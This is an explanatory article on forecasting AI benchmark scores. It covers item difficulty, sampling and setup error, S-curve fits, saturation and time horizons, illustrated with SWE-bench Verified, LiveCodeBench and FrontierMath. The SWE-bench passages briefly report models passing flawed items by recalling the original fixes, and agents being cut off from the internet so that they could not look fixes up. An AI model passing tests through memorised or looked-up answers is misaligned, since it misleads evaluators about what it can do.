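# Why AI benchmark scores are hard to forecast: uneven item difficulty, saturation and the time-horizon alternative

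## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it mean to forecast one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for AI systems, with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. Forecasters extrapolate from the past few years of results to estimate what AI systems will be able to do next year or in five years.

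Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, 14,079 of them in the test set. One high-school mathematics item uses made-up units, in which 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps. The test-taker must choose whether 28, 21, 40 or 30 daps are worth 42 baps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, and 70 yaps are worth 40 daps. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered correctly.

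A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as the mean of the item scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program can grade multiple-choice items just by finding the chosen letter in the model's output. Other items take more work to grade, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, which runs a suite of tests on the model's code.

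The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25% and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best models were above 90% by January 2025. They responded by building a new benchmark of 2,500 much harder questions. They excluded any question that the leading models of the day could already answer, so early scores were low by design.

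### From scores to a forecast

Forecasters usually predict a benchmark's frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, so frontier scores can only rise or stay level over time. The forecaster chooses a type of curve, fits it to these scores plotted against release date, and reads off its value at a later date.

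A forecast depends heavily on the type of curve it uses. The simplest option is to assume that the next result will equal the last one. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that, on yearly data, this rule had about a third less error than an average of all past results. On monthly data, methods that model a trend did better still. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so most forecasters prefer some kind of S-curve, which starts flat, rises in the middle and levels off near the top. Pimpale and colleagues fit one directly to release dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried a straight line and two S-curves on five benchmarks. The S-curves were the logistic, which is symmetrical, and the Gompertz, which approaches its upper limit more slowly than it rises from its lower one.

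*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores tend to follow an S-curve, both over time and as developers use more computing power for training. But a forecaster who knows only that the curve is roughly S-shaped still doesn't know where the steep part lies, how steep it is or how high the curve ends up.

### Capability and difficulty

A benchmark score depends on both the model's capability and the difficulty of the items, so the same model might score 90% on an easy set and 10% on a hard one. Capability is the model's underlying ability, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares capability and difficulty to the ratings given to chess players and chess puzzles. A player's chance of solving a puzzle depends on the gap between the two ratings.

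Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around human exams, turns this into a formula. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the standard version for AI models:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P(correct) is the chance that the model gets the item right, and exp is the exponential function. The model's capability is θ (theta), and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success rises as capability passes the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, the exponential is 1 and the chance is exactly one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting it right.

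When a = 1, an item one unit easier than the model's capability has θ − b = 1, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. For an item one unit harder, θ − b is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%. For more discriminating items with a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. Within each of the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten.

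The formula looks simpler in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For the item curve, the log-odds come to a(θ − b), which is a straight line in θ. With a = 1:

| Capability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 95% |
| +2 | +2 | 88% |
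| +1 | +1 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 27% |
| −2 | −2 | 12% |

One extra unit of capability always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it raises a score of 50% by 23 percentage points and a score of 88% by only 7.

Researchers estimate θ and b together from a large grid of which models got which items right. The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models and about 5,000 items. Because the data come from AI models, b measures how hard an item is for them, and people may find quite different items hard. The curve also falls toward zero for very hard items, although a model that guesses on a four-option question still succeeds a quarter of the time. Some versions add a guessing term to correct for this.

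There is also disagreement about how to measure capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a plain average treats every item as equally informative, while item response theory does not, so two models with identical scores can receive different capability estimates. They criticize evaluators for seldom stating which view they are using, and don't think either is simply correct.

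Researchers often describe an item's difficulty by its difficulty percentile, which is its rank within its own benchmark, instead of its value of b. The 90th percentile item is harder than 90% of the others, or about 178 items in a benchmark of 198. Percentiles can't be compared across benchmarks, because the 90th percentile item of a school-level test could easily be simpler than the 10th percentile item of Humanity's Last Exam.

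A model's expected score is the average of P(correct) over all the items, so it depends on both θ and the spread of item difficulties. The same models can therefore produce quite different score curves over the same years on two benchmarks with different items.

### Sampling error, setup and shape

A forecast of a benchmark score can miss for three main reasons, and they differ greatly in size.

Sampling error comes from the finite number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a model that answers a fraction s of n items correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. For a model that scores 85% on it, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs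 from roughly 80% to 90%. The same score on MMLU's 14,079 test items would have a standard error of 0.3 points. Epoch AI's own tests on GPQA Diamond gave similar standard errors to the calculated 2.5 points, with 2.2 points for GPT-5 (which scored 84.5%) and 2.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.8%).

The formula assumes that items are independent. Miller found that the true standard error could be three times as large when several questions concern the same passage of text. Part of this error matters less to a forecaster, because every model answers the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, all the scores fall together and the trend on that set remains. The error from the choice of questions becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of general capability.

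Results also vary between runs and between test setups. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this randomness accounts for two-thirds of the variance in a single run's score. Evaluators can reduce its effect by asking each question several times. Epoch AI, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

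Differences in setup are harder to average out. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and randomness settings, a range still within what chance allows on 198 items. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it act, matters far more. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a deliberately simple scaffold built by Pimpale and colleagues, while the best public scaffold using that model had reached 62.2%.

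A gap of 29 points would swamp most forecasts, but a forecaster can address this by comparing only results from one setup. In a series that mixes setups, improvements in scaffolds over the years look like improvements in the models. A frontier score also has a milder bias. Because it is the highest of many noisy results, it tends to come from a lucky run or a generous setup.

The remaining error comes from assuming the wrong shape of curve, and Krakauer's fits show that the data may do little to prevent it. Each of the five benchmarks had between 7 and 10 frontier points. Krakauer compared the curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. For MMLU, the logistic curve scored 25.9, the Gompertz 26.1 and the straight line 27.0, which is close to a tie. For GPQA Diamond, the straight line fitted clearly worse, but the two S-curves were almost level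 at 16.7 and 16.8. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the curve with the lowest AIC levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

The logistic curve for GPQA Diamond, fitted to data up to December 2025, levelled off at 92%. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* page, for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro dated February 2026. Some of that difference could be noise or test setup. Still, a model passed the supposed permanent limit about two months after the data ended, and the share of items still unsolved was nearer 5% than 8%.

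*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about a year later. Extending a straight line over another interval of the same length adds another 29 points and gives 66%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% instead adds a constant amount to the log-odds, which rose from −2.44 to −0.53, so the next value is 1.38, or 80%. Both curves fit the two known scores exactly, but their forecasts differ by 14 points, while the standard error of a 37% score on 2,500 items is only about 1 point.

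Sampling error and setup variation are about as large for a forecast of next month as for one of 2030. Shape error usually grows with distance, because curves that agree on the past can diverge later. In the nearest thing to a direct measurement, Pimpale and colleagues fitted their methods to older models and then predicted newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. An S-curve fitted straight to release dates missed the frontier scores by 12.5 points (root mean square). The best of their six methods, which first estimates a general capability measure, missed by 8.2. These figures combine all sources of error and rest on few frontier points. Sampling error can't explain much of them, because independent errors add as squares, so removing a 3-point sampling error from 12.5 leaves 12.1. Some of the remainder is irregularity, since new models arrive in jumps that no smooth curve would catch.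 Over a year or more, however, shape error is usually the largest part, and adding items or repeating runs won't reduce it.

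## Why does steady progress produce an uneven score curve, with the hardest items falling last and slowly?

The right shape for a forecast depends on how many items lie at each level of difficulty. A simplified picture makes the link exact. Suppose that a model solves every item easier than its capability and fails every harder one. If the items stand in a row from easiest to hardest, progress moves a marker along the row, and the score is the share of items behind the marker:

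S(t) = F(θ(t))

S(t) is the score at time t, θ(t) is the model's capability at that time, and F(x) is the share of items with a difficulty below x. The chain rule of calculus then gives the speed at which the score rises:

dS/dt = f(θ(t)) × dθ/dt

Here dθ/dt is the speed of capability growth, and f is the density of items, the share of the benchmark per unit of difficulty at the level the model has just reached. If capability grows by half a unit a year where each unit of difficulty holds 30% of the items, the score rises by 15 points a year. When it reaches a stretch with only 4% of the items per unit, the same growth raises the score by 2 points a year.

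So a score that levels off could mean that AI progress has slowed or that the benchmark has few items at that level of difficulty, and you can't tell which from the curve alone. In this simplified picture, steady progress produces a logistic curve only if the item difficulties follow a logistic distribution. Forecasters who fit a logistic S-curve to the scores and extend it are therefore guessing at the difficulty of items that no model has solved yet.

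### The same progress on four benchmarks

This example uses four invented benchmarks, with item difficulties between roughly 0 and 10, and a series of models whose capability starts at 0 and rises by one unit every quarter. The evenly spread benchmark has the same number of items at every level. The bell-shaped one has most of its items near 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The two-cluster one has half its items close to 2.5 and half close to 7.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. In the hard-heavy one, the number of items at each level is proportional to the difficulty.

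| Quarter | Evenly spread | Bell-shaped | Two clusters | Hard-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| 6 | 60% | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% | 92% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Capability grew at the same rate throughout, so the benchmarks give different impressions of progress only because their mixes of item difficulty differ. Between quarters 4 and 6, someone watching the bell-shaped benchmark would see a 50-point gain and report a breakthrough, while someone watching the two-cluster benchmark would report that AI progress had stalled. On the hard-heavy benchmark, progress seems to accelerate all the way to the end.

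### A worked example

A more realistic case measures tasks by how long they take a person. It assumes that the lengths in a benchmark are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median task takes 1 hour and the standard deviation is two doublings, so about two-thirds of the tasks take between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The case also assumes that the length of the longest task a model can handle doubles every four months. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives about that rate for software tasks since 2024. The paper is from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

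One standard deviation is two doublings, which take eight months, so a table of the normal distribution shows when the score will reach any given level. For instance, 60% lies 0.253 standard deviations above the median, so the score gets there about 2 months (0.253 × 8) after it reaches 50%.

| Score | Longest task the model can handle | Months after reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 0 |
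| 60% | 1.4 hours | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 hours | 4.2 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.9 hours | 10.3 |
| 95% | 9.8 hours | 13.2 |
| 99% | 25 hours | 18.6 |

Going from 50% to 60% takes about 2 months, while going from 90% to 99%, a slightly smaller gain, takes about 8.4. The score rises by 5 points a month at 50% and by a third of a point a month at 99%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the 50% and 60% results will expect 100% about ten months after the 50% result. By then the true score is about 90%, and the model still can't do the tasks that take more than 6 hours.

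A real model's chance of success falls gradually as items get harder, as in the item curve from the previous section, instead of dropping at a sharp limit. METR found that on its software tasks, the log-odds of success fell by roughly 0.6 for every doubling of task length. Using that slope in the example stretches the whole curve, so the score now takes about 3.5 months to rise from 50% to 60% and about 17 months to rise from 90% to 99%. Unreliability slows the top end even more because a model must be far more capable than an item requires before it solves that item nearly every time.

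### Why the top end usually lags

A bell-shaped benchmark has few items in its hard tail, and the gaps in difficulty between them are wide. If the worked example has 100 tasks at evenly spaced percentiles, the models solve a new task about every six days near the median. The second-hardest task takes a person about 20 hours and the hardest about 36, so the models solve the hardest more than three months after the second-hardest.

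Benchmarks probably have few very hard items partly because those items are expensive to produce. Almost any specialist can write a moderately hard question, but a question that defeats the best models needs an author at the top of the field and someone equally good to check the answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this formally by assuming that an item's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty. The paper doesn't estimate this cost curve, though the assumption seems reasonable. In the same model, an item best separates the leading systems when its difficulty equals the capability of the frontier, so as models improve, a shrinking group of hard items provides nearly all the information. Faulty items also end up among the hardest, because no amount of capability will reliably solve them.

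The hardest items don't always fall slowly. If items are evenly spread in difficulty, the last 10% fall as quickly as any other 10%, and on a benchmark with mostly hard items they fall faster. Hard items can also fall quickly when many of them require the same missing skill. OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer through its screen, may be an example. METR cites an analysis by OSWorld's developers of 550 failed attempts, more than 75% of which involved a mouse click in the wrong place. A model that learned to click accurately might solve many of those tasks at once, including some that had looked very hard. In the formula, the missing skill gives many items nearly the same difficulty, so the density there is high. METR is cautious about this explanation because models did about as badly on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks where they can read the page's underlying structure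 instead of looking at the screen.

### SWE-bench Verified by length of fix

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems from the previous section, allows a test on real data. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators put 39% of the problems at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three problems at more than four hours. The original human fix changed 5 lines of code on average in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. These labels are rough. Brand and Denain mention that when METR had engineers fix four problems from the shortest band, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

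Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) breaks down the results of 88 model runs by these bands. The models below all used the same simple scaffold:

| Model | Release | Under 15 min (194 items) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 73% | 48% | 14% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 90% | 79% | 64% | 82.0% |
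| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

The harder bands lag by about as much as the worked example suggests. The one-to-four-hour problems are four times as long as those in the middle band. That is two doublings, so at one doubling every four months they should lag by eight months. The score on the middle band was 48% in June 2025. On the longer band, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 scored 64% in April, so the longer band reached the middle band's level roughly eight to ten months later. The list has few models from before mid-2025, and a stronger model missing from it might have reached 50% on the middle band sooner, which would make the lag longer.

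However, scores on the hard band rose quickly once they started to improve. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, they gained 50 percentage points, compared with 22 for the middle band and 10 for the easiest. This fits the theory, because each band is a small benchmark with its own S-curve. The hard band was in the steep middle of its curve, while the easy band was running out of unsolved items.

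This is clearer in log-odds of success, which rose at broadly similar rates in all three bands and slightly faster in the hardest. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, they rose by 1.0 in the easiest band, 1.2 in the middle band and 1.4 in the one-to-four-hour band. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, they rose by 1.9, 2.4 and 2.6.

Progress on long problems has little effect on the overall score because there are so few of these problems. Claude Opus 5 solved more than twice the share of one-to-four-hour problems that Claude Opus 4.5 did, but those roughly 21 extra problems account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points by which the overall score rose.

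The timing of the latest gains fits steady progress less well. The total score rose by under 6 points in the five months from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, then by 15 points in at most five more months. If progress were steady, the gains should have slowed, because there are fewer items at each higher level of difficulty. Capability may have grown faster in the middle of 2026, but there is also a less flattering explanation.

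In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* noted that the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's engineers then audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them, or about 82, to be materially flawed. Most of these had tests that required details missing from the problem description. Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

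A model can pass such a test if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI's auditors found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems they considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the problem statement didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from later Django versions. If newer models remember more of these fixes, they would start solving many of the hardest items together for a single reason, much as they would after gaining a missing skill. OpenAI's audit came before Claude Opus 5, so we can only guess how much memory contributed to that model's 97%.

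A repaired benchmark gives a clearer view of the hardest problems. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems in a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. They also blocked internet access during the test so that agents couldn't look up the fixes. The systems they tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the resulting 642 problems, but between 52.9% and 98.0% on a hard subset of 51. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the full set but only 58.8% of the hard subset, which makes up 8% of the benchmark and accounts for about 21 of the model's 33 failures. So faulty items can't be the whole reason that progress on the hardest problems lags. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 98.0% of the hard subset, leaving it almost no room to improve there.

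Their results also show that models don't always solve items in the same order, contrary to the simplified picture. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set (93.2%) but far higher on the hard subset (88.2%). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, success also follows the official difficulty tiers only loosely.

### LiveCodeBench by difficulty level

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites and labels them easy, medium or hard. In mid-2025 Vals AI described current models as near-perfect on the easy problems, good on the medium ones and struggling on the hard ones. Models that did well on medium problems tended to do well on hard ones too, but a good score on the easy problems was little help in predicting the other scores.

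Overall scores rise quickly and then flatten, as this pattern predicts. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 50.3% and o3 (April 2025) scores 83.9%, a gain of 34 points in four months. Seventeen months later, in September 2026, the best score was 90.5%, less than 7 points above o3's, and 43 models scored between 84% and 90.5%.

Models have since learned to solve most of the hard problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a method for turning solved coding problems into harder ones, started from 80 hard problems in LiveCodeBench's sixth version and found 57 of them already saturated for frontier models. *PerfArena* (2026) measures the remaining gap between easy and hard problems on a related set, with 33 problems at each level from LeetCode, one of LiveCodeBench's sources. GPT-5.4 mini solved 99% of the easy problems, 94% of the medium and 73% of the hard, while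 GPT-6 Astra solved 100%, 100% and 99%. Some of the smaller model's failures cluster by skill. It scored only 24% on number theory, though the set has just three such problems.

The three labels are also not evenly spaced. METR estimated that easy, medium and hard problems take a person about 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on one of its researchers' practice times. Success rates fell much more steeply between the levels than those times would imply. If task length affected success here as it does on METR's own tasks, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than the estimated 5 times. METR thinks a true factor of 40 is unlikely and suspects that hard contest problems are also harder for reasons unrelated to length. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a forecaster would expect progress from easy to hard problems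 to take about 9 months with a factor of 5 and about 21 months with a factor of 40.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tougher relative of the benchmark, defines its difficulty levels with ratings from Codeforces. This contest site rates contestants and problems on one scale, like the chess ratings in the previous section. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones from there to 3000, and hard ones above 3000. The best model in mid-2025, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The 19 other models in the comparison also solved none of the hard problems.

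If a model's chance of success fell smoothly as problems got harder, it would still score close to zero on the hardest ones. A row of zeros therefore doesn't prove that these models lacked something essential, though Zheng and colleagues do suggest that their weak point is original insight. They rate o4-mini-high at 2116 overall. By the usual rating formula, a player at 2116 has about a 0.6% chance on a problem rated 3000, and less on anything harder. A gain of 400 rating points is a huge improvement that multiplies the odds by ten, but it would raise that chance only to about 6%. Another 400 points would bring it to roughly 38%. A forecaster who watched only the hard level would have seen almost no progress over the first 400 points, and then a sudden leap.

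### The y-axis problem

People treat the slopes, bends and jumps in a chart of benchmark scores over time as facts about AI progress. That works only if equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress, as equal distances on a thermometer represent equal changes in temperature. Nothing about a percentage of items guarantees this. Critics of benchmark charts call this general problem the y-axis problem. Whoever picks the items determines, usually without meaning to, how much room each stretch of progress takes up on the chart.

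On this view, a score is good for roughly ranking models and for recording milestones, such as the first time any model solves a certain kind of problem. It is a poor basis for the claims people most want to make, such as that progress is slowing down, that AI is halfway to expert level, or that the trend points to 80% by the end of the year. Sudden jumps are just as hard to interpret. A model that gains 20 points on a 300-problem benchmark has solved 60 more problems. It may have become broadly better, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 needed. Finding out requires looking at which problems it newly solved, because the score alone doesn't show this.

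Schools and employers have long used test scores to sort candidates, with some success. This doesn't answer the critics of percentages, because sorting needs only the order of the scores, which the critics already accept.

A better reply is that forecasters need a regular pattern, not a natural unit. A line that has been straight for a long time often stays straight, even if someone stretched the axis to make it straight. Answering this reply takes a counterexample, a trend that was straight on such an axis and then bent.

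The worked example supports this reply over short distances. The straight line through 50% and 60% predicts 70% after about four months, when the true score is 69%. It predicts 80% when the true score is 78%, and 90% when it is 84%. Stretching the axis to match the bell curve removes these errors and keeps the line straight indefinitely. But to do this the forecaster has to know the shape of the whole distribution, and past scores show only the part that the models have already passed. In the two-cluster benchmark, a forecaster who chose the axis based on the first cluster would have no warning of the empty stretch after it.

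Evidence from real benchmarks is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a straight line can be drawn for each difficulty band through the log-odds of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in June 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's in November. Extended ten months to September 2026, twice the gap between the two models, the lines give 98% in the easiest band, 97% in the middle one and 92% in the one-to-four-hour band. Claude Opus 5 scored 98%, 97% and 90%. Those predictions were close, but the same lines were 5 to 12 points too high for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and remembered fixes may have raised Claude Opus 5's scores. Straight lines through the plain percentages would have put the two easier bands well above 100%.

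On LiveCodeBench the same method fails. The log-odds rose by 1.64 between o1 and o3, and another four months at that rate would have brought the best score to 96% by August 2025. More than a year after that date, the best score was still 90.5%. A supporter of straight-line forecasts could fairly object that two results four months apart are little evidence of a trend, and that they span an unusually large improvement in OpenAI's models. Still, the density of items would lead one to expect this kind of error, because o3 had already solved most of the easy and medium problems, leaving mainly hard ones for the next models.

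## Can items at different difficulty percentiles be compared?

A difficulty percentile ranks an item within one benchmark but doesn't measure how much harder it is than another item. If models took a year to get from a benchmark's 50th percentile item to its 70th, the percentiles don't justify expecting them to need another year to reach the 90th. Percentiles also can't be compared across benchmarks, because one benchmark's easiest and hardest items may be much easier or harder than another's.

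### Order without distance

The table below gives item difficulty at several percentiles of three invented benchmarks, all on one scale. Difficulty follows a bell curve on the school quiz (mean 2, standard deviation 1) and on the research exam (mean 7, standard deviation 2). On the mixed test, it is spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Difficulty percentile | School quiz | Mixed test | Research exam |
|---|---|---|---|
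| 10th | 0.72 | 1.00 | 4.44 |
| 50th | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 60th | 2.25 | 6.00 | 7.51 |
| 85th | 3.04 | 8.50 | 9.07 |
| 90th | 3.28 | 9.00 | 9.56 |
| 95th | 3.64 | 9.50 | 10.29 |

On the school quiz, a model that has just matched the 50th percentile item needs another 0.25 units of capability to match the 60th. Going from the 85th to the 95th takes about 0.61 units, for the same reason that the last tasks in the lognormal example took so long. On the research exam, the same two steps take 0.51 and 1.22 units, and on the mixed test they take exactly 1 unit each. If capability grows by one unit a year, a step of ten percentile points could therefore take between three months and nearly fifteen.

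An item's percentile also depends on the other items in the benchmark. If the developers of a 100-item benchmark add 100 very easy items, the item that was at the 50th percentile moves to the 75th, though it is as hard as before.

The hardest items on a benchmark can't even be fully ranked by difficulty. Researchers infer difficulty from which models succeed, so two items that no model has solved are tied, even if the next model will solve one and the other will remain unsolved for ten years. On a new and difficult benchmark, most items may be unsolved, and long-range forecasts depend on those items.

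### Percentiles from different benchmarks

In the table, the 90th percentile item of the school quiz (3.28) is easier than the 10th percentile item of the research exam (4.44). On the item curve with a discrimination of 1, a model with a capability of 4 has a 67% chance of answering the quiz item correctly and a 39% chance of answering the exam item correctly. Someone who knew only the percentiles would have expected the model to do better on the exam item.

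The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, has four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The hardest problems would take a specialist several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scores 97.6% on Tier 4.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model 68 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. To pass an item, a system has to spend no more than $300 and prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none.

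For this model, a 10th percentile Erdős problem is probably harder than a 90th percentile Tier 4 problem. The format may explain part of the gap, since Erdős problems require a complete formal proof, while Tier 4 problems require only a final answer.

### Do all models find the same items hard?

Percentiles make sense only if items have a single order of difficulty, as the item curve assumes. Under that formula, a more capable model has a better chance on every item, so two models should rank in the same order on every group of items, except for luck or differences in test setup.

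Mathematicians sorted FrontierMath's problems into tiers in advance, so model scores can be used to check whether those tiers match difficulty for AI models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. If the tiers matched difficulty for the models, Tier 4 would fill the top 13% of the line, and every model would do clearly worse there than on the rest.

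Claude Fable 5 did no worse on FrontierMath's hardest tier than on the easier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI normally scores models on the private problems, with 285 in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4. So Fable 5 failed about 37 problems that mathematicians had put in the easier tiers and solved 36 that they had put in the hardest.

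A likely reason is that mathematicians judge a problem by how hard it is for people. A problem that needs an obscure technique looks impossible to someone who doesn't know the technique and fairly routine to someone who does. Models' training data covers far more techniques than any one mathematician has read about.

The models also rank differently across tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3 but behind it on Tier 4, where OpenAI lists 83.0% for Sol and 87.8% for Fable 5. The Tier 4 gap is only about two problems, so it could be due to chance.

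Reversals between subjects are larger. In the same table, Sol beats Claude Opus 5 by 83.0% to 73.2% on Tier 4 but loses by 37.3% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on scales that each combine several benchmarks in one subject. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics, with 170, but scores 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In a benchmark that mixed the two subjects, the order of difficulty would depend on which of these models took it.

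Even within one subject and one tier, models don't solve problems in a fixed order. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4 in one run. The previous record was 9 problems (19%), but earlier models had solved 13 different problems between them. If the order were fixed, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved those 13 and two more. It solved 11 of the 13 and four that no model had solved before.

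Some of this is luck. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same in both. One of those four was a problem no other model had solved. A model might solve a problem far beyond its ability once by luck, but solving this one in both runs suggests that it was easier for GPT-5 Pro than for other models.

Luck still affects the latest scores. GPT-6 Astra has solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report from September. Models have therefore solved every problem at least once. Yet the top score is 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, so even the best model missed a problem that AI can solve.

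### Tasks of the same length

Repeated runs help to separate luck from real differences between items. METR usually runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR estimates that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is near the middle of that range.

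GPT-5 got the same result on all six attempts at about two-thirds of these tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard for it, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of them and fail all six times on another 1.6%. Accounting for differences in length barely changes this. With the slope from the previous section, 0.6 log-odds for each doubling of length, the predicted chance of success falls from about 59% on a 90-minute task to about 44% on a 3-hour one. At either length, fewer than 5% of tasks would give six identical results.

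The tasks in this range would rank close together by human working time, but for GPT-5 they range from almost certain success to almost certain failure. Most of the variation in their difficulty must therefore come from something other than length.

A researcher with access to METR's data looked for features other than length that affect whether models succeed at a task. The researcher started with the gap between a model's actual success rate on each task and the rate predicted from the task's length, averaged over four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 features, including whether it resembled common training material, whether an agent could easily check its own score, and whether known methods were enough to solve it.

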